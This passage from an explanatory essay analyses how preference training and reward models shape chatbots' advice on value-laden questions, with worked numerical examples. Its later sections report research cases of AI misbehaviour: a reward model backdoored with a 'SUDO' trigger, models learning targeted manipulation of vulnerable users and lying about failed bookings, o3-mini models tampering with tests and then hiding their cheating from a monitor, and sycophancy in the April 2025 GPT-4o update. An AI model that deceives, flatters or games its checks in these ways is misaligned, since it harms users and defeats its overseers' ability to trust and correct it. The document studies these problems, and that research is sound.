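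For the question about the brother, this cautious rule would probably favour speaking to him privately, which neither camp ranks last. But if the rule is based on the first percentile, little more than 1% of raters could block an answer by objecting to it strongly enough. Letting so few people block an answer is reasonable for instructions on making a weapon, but much harder to defend when both sides of a moral dispute have serious arguments.

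Training separate models for different groups avoids averaging over those groups, but it can exaggerate the differences between them. Suppose 52% of one group and 48% of another prefer A. With β at 0.05, the first group's model would recommend A 83% of the time, and the second group's model would recommend it 17% of the time. People from the two groups would get mostly opposite advice, although the groups hardly differ. Agreement within Ali and colleagues' groups was also low, so many users would get a model that does not reflect their views.

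Separate models also need more data. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that reliably estimating a group's preferences requires some chance of seeing that group's ratings for every relevant kind of text. Describing the target group in a prompt instead needs less data, but Elle found no evidence that prompts could steer reward models away from their existing biases.

Developers could also choose a voting rule openly instead of accepting the Borda count by default. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that some rules need only the share of raters who prefer each answer in each pair. A developer could train a model to predict those shares and then apply another such rule without collecting new data. With the 55% and 45% groups above, pairwise majority voting would choose A, while the Borda count chooses B. Rules that depend on each rater's complete ranking, such as counting first choices, would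 need more information.

One objection is that choosing a rule is itself a value judgement, since different rules favour different camps. Majority voting can also fail to produce a winner. If three equal groups rank the answers A-B-D, B-D-A and D-A-B, then two-thirds of raters prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to D, and two-thirds prefer D to A. Even when there is a clear winner, requiring a chatbot to always give it deliberately collapses the raters' differing views into one answer.

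The remaining option is for the chatbot to set out the case for reporting the brother and the case for speaking to him, then leave the decision to the user. Ordinary preference training might not produce this behaviour, even if everyone found it acceptable. Suppose both the 55% who put the law first and the 45% who put family first rank this balanced answer between A and B. The average vote shares are then 0.55 for A, 0.50 for the balanced answer and 0.45 for B. With β at 0.05 and an even reference policy over the three, the chatbot would recommend A 93% of the time and give the balanced answer 6% of the time. A developer who wants balanced answers would have to reward them deliberately.

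That policy has drawbacks too. The user asked for advice and may need it. Someone has to decide which questions deserve a balanced answer, and people disagree about that as well. A person who thinks reporting tax fraud is plainly a duty would not accept that the question has two sides. A balanced answer may also favour one outcome, because a user left undecided may do nothing, and the fraud would then go unreported.

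## Values from the base model and effects of wording

Raters can settle a moral question for a reward model only if their comparisons cover it. Suppose again that they have compared reporting the brother (A) and speaking to him privately (B) only with the insult (C), and chose each over C 98% of the time. The best-fitting scores for A and B are equal, but raising A's score by 0.1 and lowering B's by 0.1 increases the average loss by only about 0.1%, as does the opposite change. With β at 0.05 and an even reference policy, the chatbot would recommend A 98% of the time after the first change and 2% of the time after the second.

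The comparisons barely favour one outcome over the other, so other factors determine which one the reward model scores higher. A reward model usually starts as a copy of a language model and keeps much of what that model learned in earlier training, which can affect its scores. The wording of the two answers can also change the scores.

### Scoring every one-word answer

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, gave ten open reward models the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer, including word fragments and pieces of computer code. The vocabularies contain about 128,000 tokens for models built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma 2.

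One developer trained two of the ten models on the same preference data. The one built on Gemma scored versions of "love" highest, while the one built on Llama scored "freedom" highest.

However, "freedom" led only narrowly. The Llama-based model gave it a score of 3.36 and gave "LOVE" 3.25. Raters would pick "freedom" only 53% of the time, according to the Bradley-Terry formula. The same model gave lower-case "love" 2.28, so capitalising the word raised its score by about nine times the gap between "freedom" and "LOVE".

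Across all ten reward models, the base model (the language model each was built on) explained about 27% of the variation in how similarly pairs of them ranked the tokens. It explained little more once the researchers accounted for each reward model's place on RewardBench, a public leaderboard. The two explanations are hard to separate with so few models, because the three largest Gemma-based models held three of the top five places.

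Both of the developer's models gave very low scores to some words for minority groups, including "homosexuals", probably because such words appear often in rejected answers. Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. When the question asked for the worst thing ever, this was true of eight of the ten models even after the researchers controlled for how positive or negative each word was. They suspect that the base model's familiarity with common words affects the scores.

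### Agency and communion

A result from a single question and a single pair of models could be a fluke. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) therefore used psychologists' lists of words for two broad kinds of value. Agency concerns individual goals, with words such as "freedom", "success" and "ability". Communion concerns relationships, with words such as "love", "family" and "friendship".

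The researchers had the same ten reward models score 263 of these words as answers to 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. They tested only the listed words because scoring whole vocabularies 54 times would have taken too much computation.

When the question was about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed when the question was about the worst thing.

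The differences had a Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the spread within each group, and psychologists usually call values around 0.4 small to medium. If the rankings followed a normal distribution, a randomly chosen ranking of agency words from a Llama-based model would be higher than one from a Gemma-based model about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the base model made no difference.

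The highest-scoring words matter most for training a chatbot. The top ten tokens included, on average, five communion words and no agency words in the Gemma-based models, and 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words in the Llama-based models.

A second set of word lists, covering authority, care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity, gave a less clear result. In answer to the positive questions, Llama-based models ranked authority and fairness words higher than Gemma-based models did, while Gemma-based models ranked care, loyalty and sanctity words higher. Only the difference for care reversed when the question asked for the worst thing. Llama-based models ranked authority words higher as both the best and the worst thing, so that difference may have little to do with approval of authority.

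### Tracing the difference to the base model

The agency and communion pattern was already present in the language models themselves. Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B showed the same differences in the probabilities they gave to the listed words, both in their assistant versions and in the versions that had gone through only pretraining, the initial training on huge amounts of text.

They also asked what reward would turn Gemma into Llama. The rearrangement behind DPO gives β × ln(π_Llama/π_Gemma), plus a constant. This ratio can be enormous for tokens that neither model would ever write. The researchers therefore dropped β and weighted the logarithm by the token's average probability under the two models:

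½(p + q) × (ln q − ln p)

where p is the token's probability under Gemma and q its probability under Llama. Of 85,517 shared tokens, "Freedom" scored highest. "Love" came second from the bottom, above only a formatting symbol. The researchers repeated the calculation for 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models, ranging from 1 to 70 billion parameters. "Freedom" beat "Love" in all 21, and the gap usually grew with the size of the models.

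If a chatbot and its reward model share a base model, an inherited leaning can enter training twice, through the reference policy and through the reward. Suppose the reference policy recommends A 60% of the time and B 40%, and the reward model scores A 0.1 higher than B because of the inherited leaning. With β at 0.1, the trained chatbot recommends A 80% of the time.

### How far more comparisons close the gap

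Published reward models differ in many ways besides their base models, so Christian and colleagues trained their own from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same settings and comparisons for both.

When the two reward models were trained on about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between them was widest at the start and narrowed early. The Gemma-based model came to score agency words such as "choice" higher, and the Llama-based model did the same for communion words such as "families". The rankings settled about a third of the way through training, but a gap remained.

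Christian and colleagues then trained on 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from a second dataset. Larger amounts reduced the gap between Llama and Gemma, and the source of the data mattered little. They conclude that reducing the gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more.

The reward model built on a third base model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B, favoured communion even more than Gemma's did, and its gap from the other two remained even after 100,000 comparisons. The researchers adjusted only a small set of added parameters in each model, which may have left more of the base model's influence in place than full retraining would.

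One outside developer's models still showed a striking gap after more than 630,000 comparisons. That developer's method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to write text, and it may also preserve the base model's values. The "love" and "freedom" pair came from the same developer, so it may be an unusually strong example of inheritance.

### From one word to advice

A reward model that ranks "family" above "success" as the greatest thing ever will not necessarily score advice to speak to the brother above advice to report him. Advising the user about his brother is a very different task, and the case for reporting him can also appeal to relationships, for example by citing what the user owes to other taxpayers.

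Christian and colleagues acknowledge that short answers limit the questions they can study. In their 2025 paper, they also used a search algorithm to build high-scoring answers of several tokens and found similar patterns, but this still does not test moral reasoning. The main analysis uses ranks, which do not show the size of the reward gaps, so a move of many places may reflect a tiny difference in score. The researchers did not train chatbots with the contrasting reward models to see whether the chatbots gave different advice.

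The pattern held across the 54 questions, which varied in their adjective, time frame and request for a short answer, and this is some evidence of stability. In the 2025 paper, replacing "greatest" with "best" hardly changed the token rankings. Replacing it with "worst" changed them a great deal, as it should, although the new rankings were not an exact reversal of the old ones. A few answers, including "depends", scored well on both questions.

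### Rewordings that reverse a verdict

Changing the wording of the answers can have a larger effect. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) defines a reward model as unstable on a pair of answers if it scores the better answer higher at first, but scores the worse one higher after a change that preserves the meaning and doesn't alter which answer people prefer. A single such change is enough, however unusual.

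The researchers looked for these changes in two main ways. In the first, they found the five tokens in each answer that most affected its score and had GPT-4o reword the text at those points. They repeated this up to 15 times, stopping when the verdict reversed. In the second, they added a warning to the better answer, such as "This response may be harmful or misleading", and an endorsement to the worse one. They tried up to five pairs of phrases.

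The table shows how often each method reversed a correct verdict. The harmlessness pairs come from HH-RLHF. TruthfulQA is a set of factual questions that people often answer wrongly.

| Reward model | Harmlessness, reworded | Harmlessness, phrases added | TruthfulQA, reworded | TruthfulQA, phrases added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, built on Llama | 41% | 36% | 63% | 85% |
| Skywork, built on Qwen | 38% | 33% | 64% | 72% |
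| Beaver | 53% | 76% | 60% | 99% |
| Poisoned model | 31% | 27% | 28% | 24% |

Other researchers had trained the poisoned model to misbehave when a prompt contained the word "SUDO". Adding that word reversed 93% of its correct verdicts on harmlessness and 97% on TruthfulQA.

These figures measure how often a determined search succeeds, so they probably overstate the effect of ordinary variation in wording. Some of the changes may also have altered the meaning. A warning that an answer is misleading is a claim about that answer, and a reader who believed it might reasonably change their preference. The researchers told GPT-4o to preserve the meaning, but they don't describe checking whether human raters still preferred the same answers.

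Many of the original verdicts may have been fragile. Before any rewording, the first three models in the table were right on only 53% to 64% of the harmlessness pairs and 14% to 28% of the TruthfulQA pairs. The researchers tested only correct verdicts, so the results don't show how often rewording would have fixed a mistake.

None of the test items were moral dilemmas. The harmlessness pairs have some ethical content, such as a reply to a user who says he feels better when drunk, but each pair has an answer that the dataset treats as better. When two answers to a value-laden question are nearly tied, a smaller change of wording might reverse their order.

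Even so, a targeted search is not an unrealistic test, because reward training is itself a search for high-scoring text. Suppose the average scores are 2.0 for A and 1.8 for B, the reference policy gives each piece of advice equally often, and the scores of different wordings follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s. Averaging exp(reward/β) over the wordings gives each piece of advice an effective reward of

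average score + s²/(2β)

With β at 0.1 and the same spread s for both, the chatbot recommends A 88% of the time. If s is 0.1 for A and 0.3 for B, the effective gap changes from +0.2 to −0.2 and A's share falls to 12%. The chatbot then recommends B more often because B's best wordings score very highly, even though A has the higher average score. This would happen only if training ran long enough to find those wordings.

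### Two attempts at a repair

*Preference Instability* also tests two methods for correcting the reversed verdicts without retraining the reward models. Both use a sparse autoencoder, which translates a model's internal activity into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. Feature steering suppresses the 200 features that increase most when someone alters the text. Residual correction learns how much to add to or subtract from each score, based on all the features.

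On the harmlessness pairs, residual correction restored 81% to 100% of the verdicts that added phrases had reversed, depending on the reward model, but only 21% to 65% of those that rewording had reversed. It also kept 85% to 98% of correct verdicts on unaltered pairs. Feature steering restored 26% to 44% of the verdicts that rewording had reversed and did more damage elsewhere, lowering the Qwen-based model's score on RewardBench 2 from 83% to 60%.

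Further tests suggest that the problem of rewording remains largely unsolved. In the poisoned model, suppressing 200 random features restored 34.8% of the reworded verdicts, almost as many as the 35.4% restored by suppressing the selected features. For the Llama-based Skywork model, residual correction restored 21% when GPT-4o did the rewording and only 18% when Claude did. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* suggests that rewording may affect features that also carry legitimate meaning, which would make it hard to remove the effect of rewording without also removing that meaning.

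### When training changes a chatbot's stance

The strongest evidence against high sensitivity comes from research on chatbots rather than reward models. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked language models 550 value-laden questions over the course of training. The questions covered 11 topics, including abortion and immigration. GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, opposing or neutral, and its labels matched the researchers' own for 92% of a sample of 100 answers.

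Supervised fine-tuning, or training on example answers, changed the models' stances quickly. Fine-tuning a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, raised its probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. Fine-tuning it instead on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, raised the probability of a neutral answer by only one point and that of a supportive answer by 15.

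These changes matched the examples in each dataset. In WildChat, 72% of the relevant conversations were neutral, and 62% of a sample of those were refusals. In Alpaca, 67% of the relevant examples were supportive. Neither dataset was meant to teach political or moral values.

Bhatia and colleagues then applied preference training with two standard datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, and describe the resulting changes in stance as minimal. On abortion, none of the three training methods used with UltraFeedback raised support or opposition by more than 11 points. But one method raised support for climate action by 27 points, which many people would not consider minimal.

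The researchers attribute the generally small changes to the data. In most pairs, the chosen and rejected answers took nearly the same stance and differed mainly in length, tone or style. To test this explanation, they had another language model write a supporting and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. They then trained once with the supporting answers marked as chosen and once with the opposing answers marked as chosen.

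The next table shows the results on abortion for the Llama model trained on WildChat. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is a reinforcement learning method that uses a separate reward model. SimPO resembles DPO but has no reference policy.

| Method | Change in support when raters "chose" support | Change in opposition when raters "chose" opposition |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | +84 points | +90 points |
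| SimPO | +43 points | 0 points |
| PPO | −1 point | +1 point |

Preference training can therefore reverse a stance when the chosen and rejected answers clearly disagree. But the experiment made a large change by reversing every label, so it doesn't show how the model would respond if only a slim majority of labels favoured one stance.

The comparison between methods is less reliable. DPO's learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was 20 times that of the other two methods, which may explain part of its larger effect. PPO also moved stances substantially in the models trained on Alpaca, raising opposition to progressive economic policies by 54 points. The paper reports identical changes for two Alpaca-trained models, so at least one set is probably a mistake.

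In the experiments with PPO, a smaller β allowed larger changes in stance, as expected from the penalised objective. For DPO, the paper's text states that a larger β allows larger changes, which conflicts with the DPO formula.

Bhatia and colleagues' results are compatible with those of Christian and colleagues because the two groups studied different stages of training. Bhatia and colleagues did not study how much of a stance comes from pretraining. Training on example answers that consistently take one position can quickly override a language model's starting values, while training on ordinary preference comparisons may leave them largely in place.

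### Few comparisons carry the moral signal

If the chosen and rejected answers in preference data mostly take the same position, the reward model learns to score length, tone and phrasing. It learns little about questions such as whether law should come before family. Most of the comparisons can therefore have little effect on the model's position on such questions, and the base model's influence remains. When two answers do take different positions, a difference in phrasing may outweigh the difference in substance.

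The version of UltraFeedback that Bhatia and colleagues used contains 60,908 pairs. Suppose only 600 set legal duty against family loyalty, and raters chose duty in 312 and loyalty in 288. Relabelling thousands of the other pairs could change the chatbot's style but would have little effect on how it handles this conflict. Switching 13 of the duty choices to loyalty would give loyalty the majority while changing only 0.02% of the dataset.

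The real number of such pairs is unknown, and the reward model may also learn something about the conflict from other text. Randomly changing 1% of all labels would affect about six of the 600 pairs, usually including some on each side, and would rarely reverse the majority.

Developers could reduce the influence of the base model and of wording by having raters compare pairs of equally well-written answers that differ only in the position they take. The model's advice would then depend more on who the raters were.

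## Adding or reweighting a reward signal

Developers such as OpenAI combine several reward signals, each with its own weight. Even a reward model that matched its raters perfectly on moral questions might therefore supply only part of the reward. Changing a weight can reverse a chatbot's advice even when the raters and the reward models stay the same.

### Where two answers change places

Suppose the user makes clear that he hopes he won't have to report his brother. A frank answer explains why he may need to, while a flattering one praises his loyalty and tells him not to worry. One reward model scores the quality of each answer, and another predicts how much the user will approve of it. The combined reward weights predicted approval by w and quality by 1 − w.

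| Answer | Quality | Approval | Combined, w = 0.28 | Combined, w = 0.30 | Combined, w = 0.32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.776 | 0.760 | 0.744 |
| Flattering | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.756 | 0.760 | 0.764 |

The frank answer leads by 0.3 on quality and trails by 0.7 on approval, so the reward gap between them is 0.3(1 − w) − 0.7w, or 0.3 − w. They tie when w is 0.3. In general, if one answer leads by q on quality and the other by a on approval, they change places at

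w = q/(q + a)

If the reference policy is equally likely to give either answer and the KL penalty coefficient β is 0.01, raising the reward weight w from 0.28 to 0.32 lowers the probability of the frank answer from 88% to 12%. With β at 0.1, the same increase would lower it only from 55% to 45%.

The total reward barely reflects this change. Averaged over the trained chatbot's answers, it falls from 0.774 to 0.762, while average quality falls from 0.96 to 0.74 and average approval rises from 0.28 to 0.82. A developer who tracked only the total might miss a change that would be obvious from the separate signals.

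If one answer scores higher on both signals, it ranks first at any weight w. Where the signals disagree, the ranking reverses at some value of w, which can differ for each question. If these values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, moving w from 0.28 to 0.32 would reverse the ranking on about 4% of the questions where the signals disagree.

The effect of a weight also depends on the scale of the scores it multiplies. If a retrained approval model doubled its scores for the two answers, from 0.2 and 0.9 to 0.4 and 1.8, the switching point would fall to 0.18. The flattering answer would win at the unchanged weight of 0.28.

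A third answer can remove the problem if it scores well enough on both signals. A reply that is frank about the law and kind about the brother might score 0.9 on quality and 0.6 on approval. It would then beat both of the other answers at any weight between 0.2 and 0.4, and at β = 0.01 the chatbot would choose it 98% of the time at weights of both 0.28 and 0.32. If it scored only 0.84 on quality and 0.54 on approval, it would not come first at any weight.

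### Several reward models in one training run

Developers may also use different reward models for different kinds of prompt, such as one for safety and another for general quality. Xu extends the theory of *The Policy Cliff* to this case. The language model isn't told which kind of prompt it has received, so it has to infer this from the text. Xu assumes that it behaves as though it were maximising an effective reward,

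r_eff(answer) = w₁r₁(answer) + w₂r₂(answer) + … + w_N r_N(answer)

where r₁ to r_N are the rewards from the N reward models. The weights depend on the text so far and always add up to 1.

If no reward model's scores change by more than ε, the effective reward can't change by more than ε either, because it is a weighted average of those scores. As with a single reward, values therefore change smoothly, a tie can still produce a jump, and an entropy bonus removes the jump. Xu breaks a tie by making the same tiny change to every reward model, so the average changes by the same amount. If only one model changes, the change is multiplied by that model's weight. A change to a safety reward model should therefore matter most on prompts that the language model treats as safety questions. The question about the brother mentions a crime but is about family and duty, so it might draw on several reward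 models.

Xu keeps the weights fixed and varies the rewards, but changing a weight also changes the effective reward. Moving a weight of 0.04 from quality to approval changes the frank answer's reward by 0.04 × 0.8, or 0.032. His results apply in the same way to a change of that size, provided the weights don't depend on the rewards.

The effective reward is the weakest part of the analysis because it is a guess about what the language model learns, except in special cases where it matches the real training objective. One such case is when every reward model covers the same mix of prompts and each one's weight equals its share of training.

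The two runs described earlier differed only in the safety reward model. Xu's third run used the same reward models as the first but left out about 200 training prompts that annotators had found hard to classify as unsafe or normal. Xu reports a large difference in performance on safety and human-value benchmarks. The rewards for harmlessness and helpfulness may conflict on such prompts, so these prompts could have an unusual influence on how the model balances the two.

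However, Xu does not state how many prompts remained, and the objection about random variation between runs applies here too. He also cites work by Liang and colleagues in which removing one dataset from a mixture changed performance on several other tests. Xu calls this only suggestive, since removing a whole dataset may be a large change to the effective reward.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

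The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew is a real case of an added reward signal. OpenAI began releasing it in ChatGPT on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company could see the problem, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

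For updates like this one, OpenAI tests many minor adjustments separately and then combines them in a single model. This update included changes to user feedback, memory and the freshness of the data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in check.

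The frank and flattering answers show how changes that look harmless separately might do this. Suppose approval starts with a weight of 0.20 and two changes each raise it by 0.06. At β = 0.01, either change alone leaves the frank answer at 98%, so each would pass a test. Together they raise the weight to 0.32, and the frank answer falls to 12%. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI's real reward may not have worked this way.

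OpenAI did not detect the problem in its tests before the launch. The model generally did well on standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test, which compares versions on live users, seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because users had responded well. None of the evaluations used to make that decision measured sycophancy. The measures in OpenAI's A/B tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, which the company had just begun using as a reward signal in training, so a model that had learned to win approval would probably do well on such a test.

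OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment. The account includes no weights and no ablations (retrained versions that each leave out one change), so it doesn't show how much the thumbs signal contributed or whether the change in weight was small. Memory may have played a part, since OpenAI had seen it worsen sycophancy in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. The company also didn't publish a measure of how much more sycophantic the model became. It had expected a "fairly subtle" update, but that doesn't tell us the size of any change in reward.

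### When a reward model already favours agreement

Sycophancy can also grow without a new signal, if an existing reward model scores agreement slightly too high. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, calculate by how much. They consider prompts in which the user expresses a false belief. Let p be the share of the reference policy's answers that agree with the user. Let m₁ be the average of exp(reward/β) over agreeing answers, and m₀ the same average over answers that correct the user. Training then changes the share that agree by

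p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)/Z

where Z is p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀. Agreement becomes more common exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀.

When optimisation is weak (large β), the change is roughly the difference in average reward multiplied by p(1 − p)/β, the slope found earlier for a choice between two answers.

The factor p(1 − p) is almost zero if the reference policy nearly always corrects the user, and Shapira and colleagues conclude that a confident model is effectively protected. But a small β removes this protection, as it does for any reference policy that strongly favours one response. If the reference policy agrees with the user 2% of the time and agreement earns 0.1 more reward than correction, training at β = 1 raises the rate of agreement to 2.2%, while training at β = 0.01 raises it to 99.8%.

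Stronger optimisation, meaning a lower β, can also reverse the direction of the change. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while 99% of corrections score 0 and the other 1% score 2. Agreement has a much higher average score, and training makes it more common as long as β is above about 0.22. Below that, the few corrections that score 2 dominate m₀, and training makes agreement rarer. The average reward gap therefore reliably predicts the direction of the change only when optimisation is weak.

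The reward gap comes from the raters' choices. If those choices fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly, the gap in average reward equals the average log-odds that raters pick an agreeing answer over a correcting one. A few lopsided pairs can therefore strongly affect the gap. Suppose raters pick agreement 60% of the time in 95% of pairs, but only once in 10,000 in the remaining 5%. They would choose agreement in 57% of all comparisons, yet the average log-odds would be −0.08, so the reward model would slightly favour correction on average.

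Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias towards agreement is worse when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer, as users do when they give a thumbs-up, because someone with a mistaken belief may like to see it confirmed.

The researchers tested how often reward models favour agreement by adding a mistaken belief to factual questions, with phrases such as "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure". In other prompts, the user challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses and scored them with open reward models of roughly 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on about 30% to 40% of prompts.

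They then used best-of-n sampling with a separate language model. Sycophancy increased with the number of samples on the prompts where agreement had scored higher, and decreased on the others. The language model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

In this test of direction, the researchers sorted prompts by an existing reward gap instead of changing the reward. The main objection is that they used different instructions to produce the two kinds of response. The instruction to agree may also have made responses sound warmer or more confident, and the researchers did not control for length or strength of sentiment. Most of the questions were factual, but one asked the model for its favourite colour and suggested blue, so there was no error to correct.

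### Training for an audience's approval

Two other groups trained language models directly on approval, a much larger change than giving it a little more weight. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its answers, and the researchers then trained it repeatedly on the answers rated especially good or bad.

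In one setting, simulated users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as stealing or taking drugs. When all of them rewarded encouragement, the model learned within a few rounds of training to encourage them. In another setting, users asked about politics. The model already tended to agree with them, and training made it agree more, even with extreme views.

Williams and colleagues then reduced the share of therapy users who rewarded harmful encouragement to 2%. The model learned to give those users harmful encouragement while still giving the other 98% appropriate advice. It could tell them apart because each conversation began with a description of the user, and the vulnerable users were described as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model still targeted them when the descriptions did not call them gullible.

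Whether this counts as a small change with a large effect depends on which users are included in the average. Across all users, 2% of the feedback changed, and even if every vulnerable user received harmful encouragement, the overall rate would rise by only two percentage points. For the vulnerable users, both the reward and the advice changed completely. The experiment therefore shows training concentrating harm on the people whose feedback rewards it, rather than a slight shift in everyone's feedback reversing everyone's advice. The harm did not show up in overall scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, where the model trained with 2% vulnerable users looked no worse than the original.

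The main objection is the lack of real users. The researchers reply that their result needs only a small minority of people to give such feedback, which they find plausible. Some evidence from human evaluators is consistent with their result. In a study by Wen, Zhong and colleagues that Xu cites, people rated a model 9.4 points better after RLHF, while its true performance fell 1.8 points.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two models of about 8 billion parameters to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Twenty simulated people chose between two messages about the same product, candidate or news event, and the model learned to write more like the winner. In a second version, called text feedback, it also learned to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o then checked the messages for harmful content, and human evaluators validated its judgements. The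 table gives the results for text feedback. A win rate of 50% means the audience liked the trained and original models' messages equally.

| Model | Task | Win rate of trained model | Harm measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Sales | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Llama | Sales | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen | Elections | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
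| Llama | Elections | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Qwen | Social media | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Llama | Social media | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts rose by 189%, but this was an increase of only 3.1 percentage points. Across all the harms and both training methods, harm increased in 18 of 20 comparisons. The two exceptions were Llama's social media posts, where disinformation fell. The abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but those figures come from different training methods. The method that produced the 6.3% gain raised misrepresentation by 5.7%.

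The gains in approval seem to hold for real people too. When people compared the Llama sales pitches, they preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56%).

It is less certain that the pursuit of approval caused the harm. Qwen's misrepresentation rose by 40% in sales, where the audience barely preferred the trained model. On 1,024 products, that would be a rise from about nine misleading pitches to 13. Fine-tuning a model on its own messages might have some effect whichever messages the audience picks, and training another model on randomly picked messages would help test this. The experiment also used the audience's choice as the whole training signal, so it can't show what a small increase in the weight of approval would do.

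### Correcting one signal with another

A developer who finds that training rewards flattery can add a signal against it. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of every answer that agrees with a false belief. They prove that the smallest correction that stops agreement from increasing is

λ = β × ln(m₁/m₀)

or zero if m₁ is no larger than m₀. With approval at a weight of 0.32, the flattering answer leads by 0.02, so a penalty of 0.02 returns the two answers to an even split. A penalty of 0.05 would reduce the flattering answer to 5%. The corrected reward has a switching point too, and at a small β a slightly wrong penalty can overshoot.

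Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would be impractical, so Shapira and colleagues also describe a single penalty for all prompts that keeps the average rate of agreement steady. Agreement could still rise on some prompts and fall on others. They did not test the penalty, but they cite work by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement reduced sycophancy under best-of-n sampling.

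Corrections can also replace one harmful behaviour with another. Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety data into training, up to 75% of the total. This did little to reduce the harmful therapy advice, although the model scored better on tests of sycophancy and toxicity. They also used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data, which often helped. But in a setting where the chatbot had learned to claim that failed travel bookings had succeeded, this filtering stopped the lying, and the model learned to talk users out of booking instead.

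In a similar case from programming that Xu recounts, OpenAI trained o3-mini models with a grader that checked only whether code passed its tests. The models learned to tamper with the tests, with attempts reaching nearly 80%. In a follow-up experiment, researchers added a penalty for reasoning that a monitor flagged as cheating. The model solved more tasks honestly than it did without the penalty, but it still cheated, and the monitor caught almost none of it. Xu interprets this as a jump from open to hidden cheating, but acknowledges that nobody knows how large the change in reward was.

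The penalty on agreement also causes problems on value-laden questions, because it is meant for users who have a fact wrong. The user who would rather not report his brother holds a defensible view, and so does someone who feels obliged to report. If a developer penalised agreement with both, the chatbot would tend to urge the first user to report his brother and the second to keep quiet.

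## Slightly wrong learned values under strong optimisation

A developer can correct a reward that favours agreement only if they know about the bias. Learned values may also be slightly wrong in ways that nobody has noticed. For example, a learner that infers values from people's choices can get those values wrong if it misunderstands how people choose. Optimisation can then make the error worse, because a search for high scores tends to find options whose scores are too high.

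### Inferring values from imperfect choices

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's reward function from their actions. This requires a human model, an assumption about how people's values lead to their choices. Under a common human model, Boltzmann rationality, the probability of each action is proportional to the exponential of its value, so people make serious mistakes less often than minor ones. For a choice between two options, this is the Bradley-Terry formula used to train chatbots' reward models, so those reward models depend on a human model too.

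A learner with the wrong model of how people make decisions may mistake a person's error for a preference. In an example from Chan, Critch and Dragan's *Human irrationality* (2021), a short-sighted person in a simple grid world walks to a nearby reward because they don't look far enough ahead to consider a better one. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality would conclude that the person values the nearby reward almost as much as the distant one. In the paper's tests, using the wrong model of the person harmed inference of their preferences much more than differences between kinds of irrationality did.

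Learning the human model from the same behaviour doesn't solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that behaviour alone does not determine values, even for a learner that prefers simple explanations. If a man reports his brother for tax fraud, he may have done it because he values the law, or he may value his family more and have made a mistake. Both explanations fit what he did, so the learner needs an outside assumption to decide between them.

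### How wrong the human model can be

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked whether a learner with a nearly correct model of human behaviour will infer nearly correct values. They measured the model's error as the divergence between a person's real action probabilities and those the learner assumes.

In the worst case, a small error in the assumed model of a person's behaviour can cause a large error in the inferred reward. For any set of observed actions in a task with continuous actions, it is possible to construct a person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the assumed model, but whose true reward parameter is at least half the possible range away from the inferred one. In one example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and a single parameter determines whether they like low or high numbers. The learner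 sees them pick 1 and infers that they like high numbers. The person actually likes low numbers but hugely overvalues a tiny region around 1. That region is so narrow that it barely affects the divergence from the assumed model, but the only observation falls inside it.

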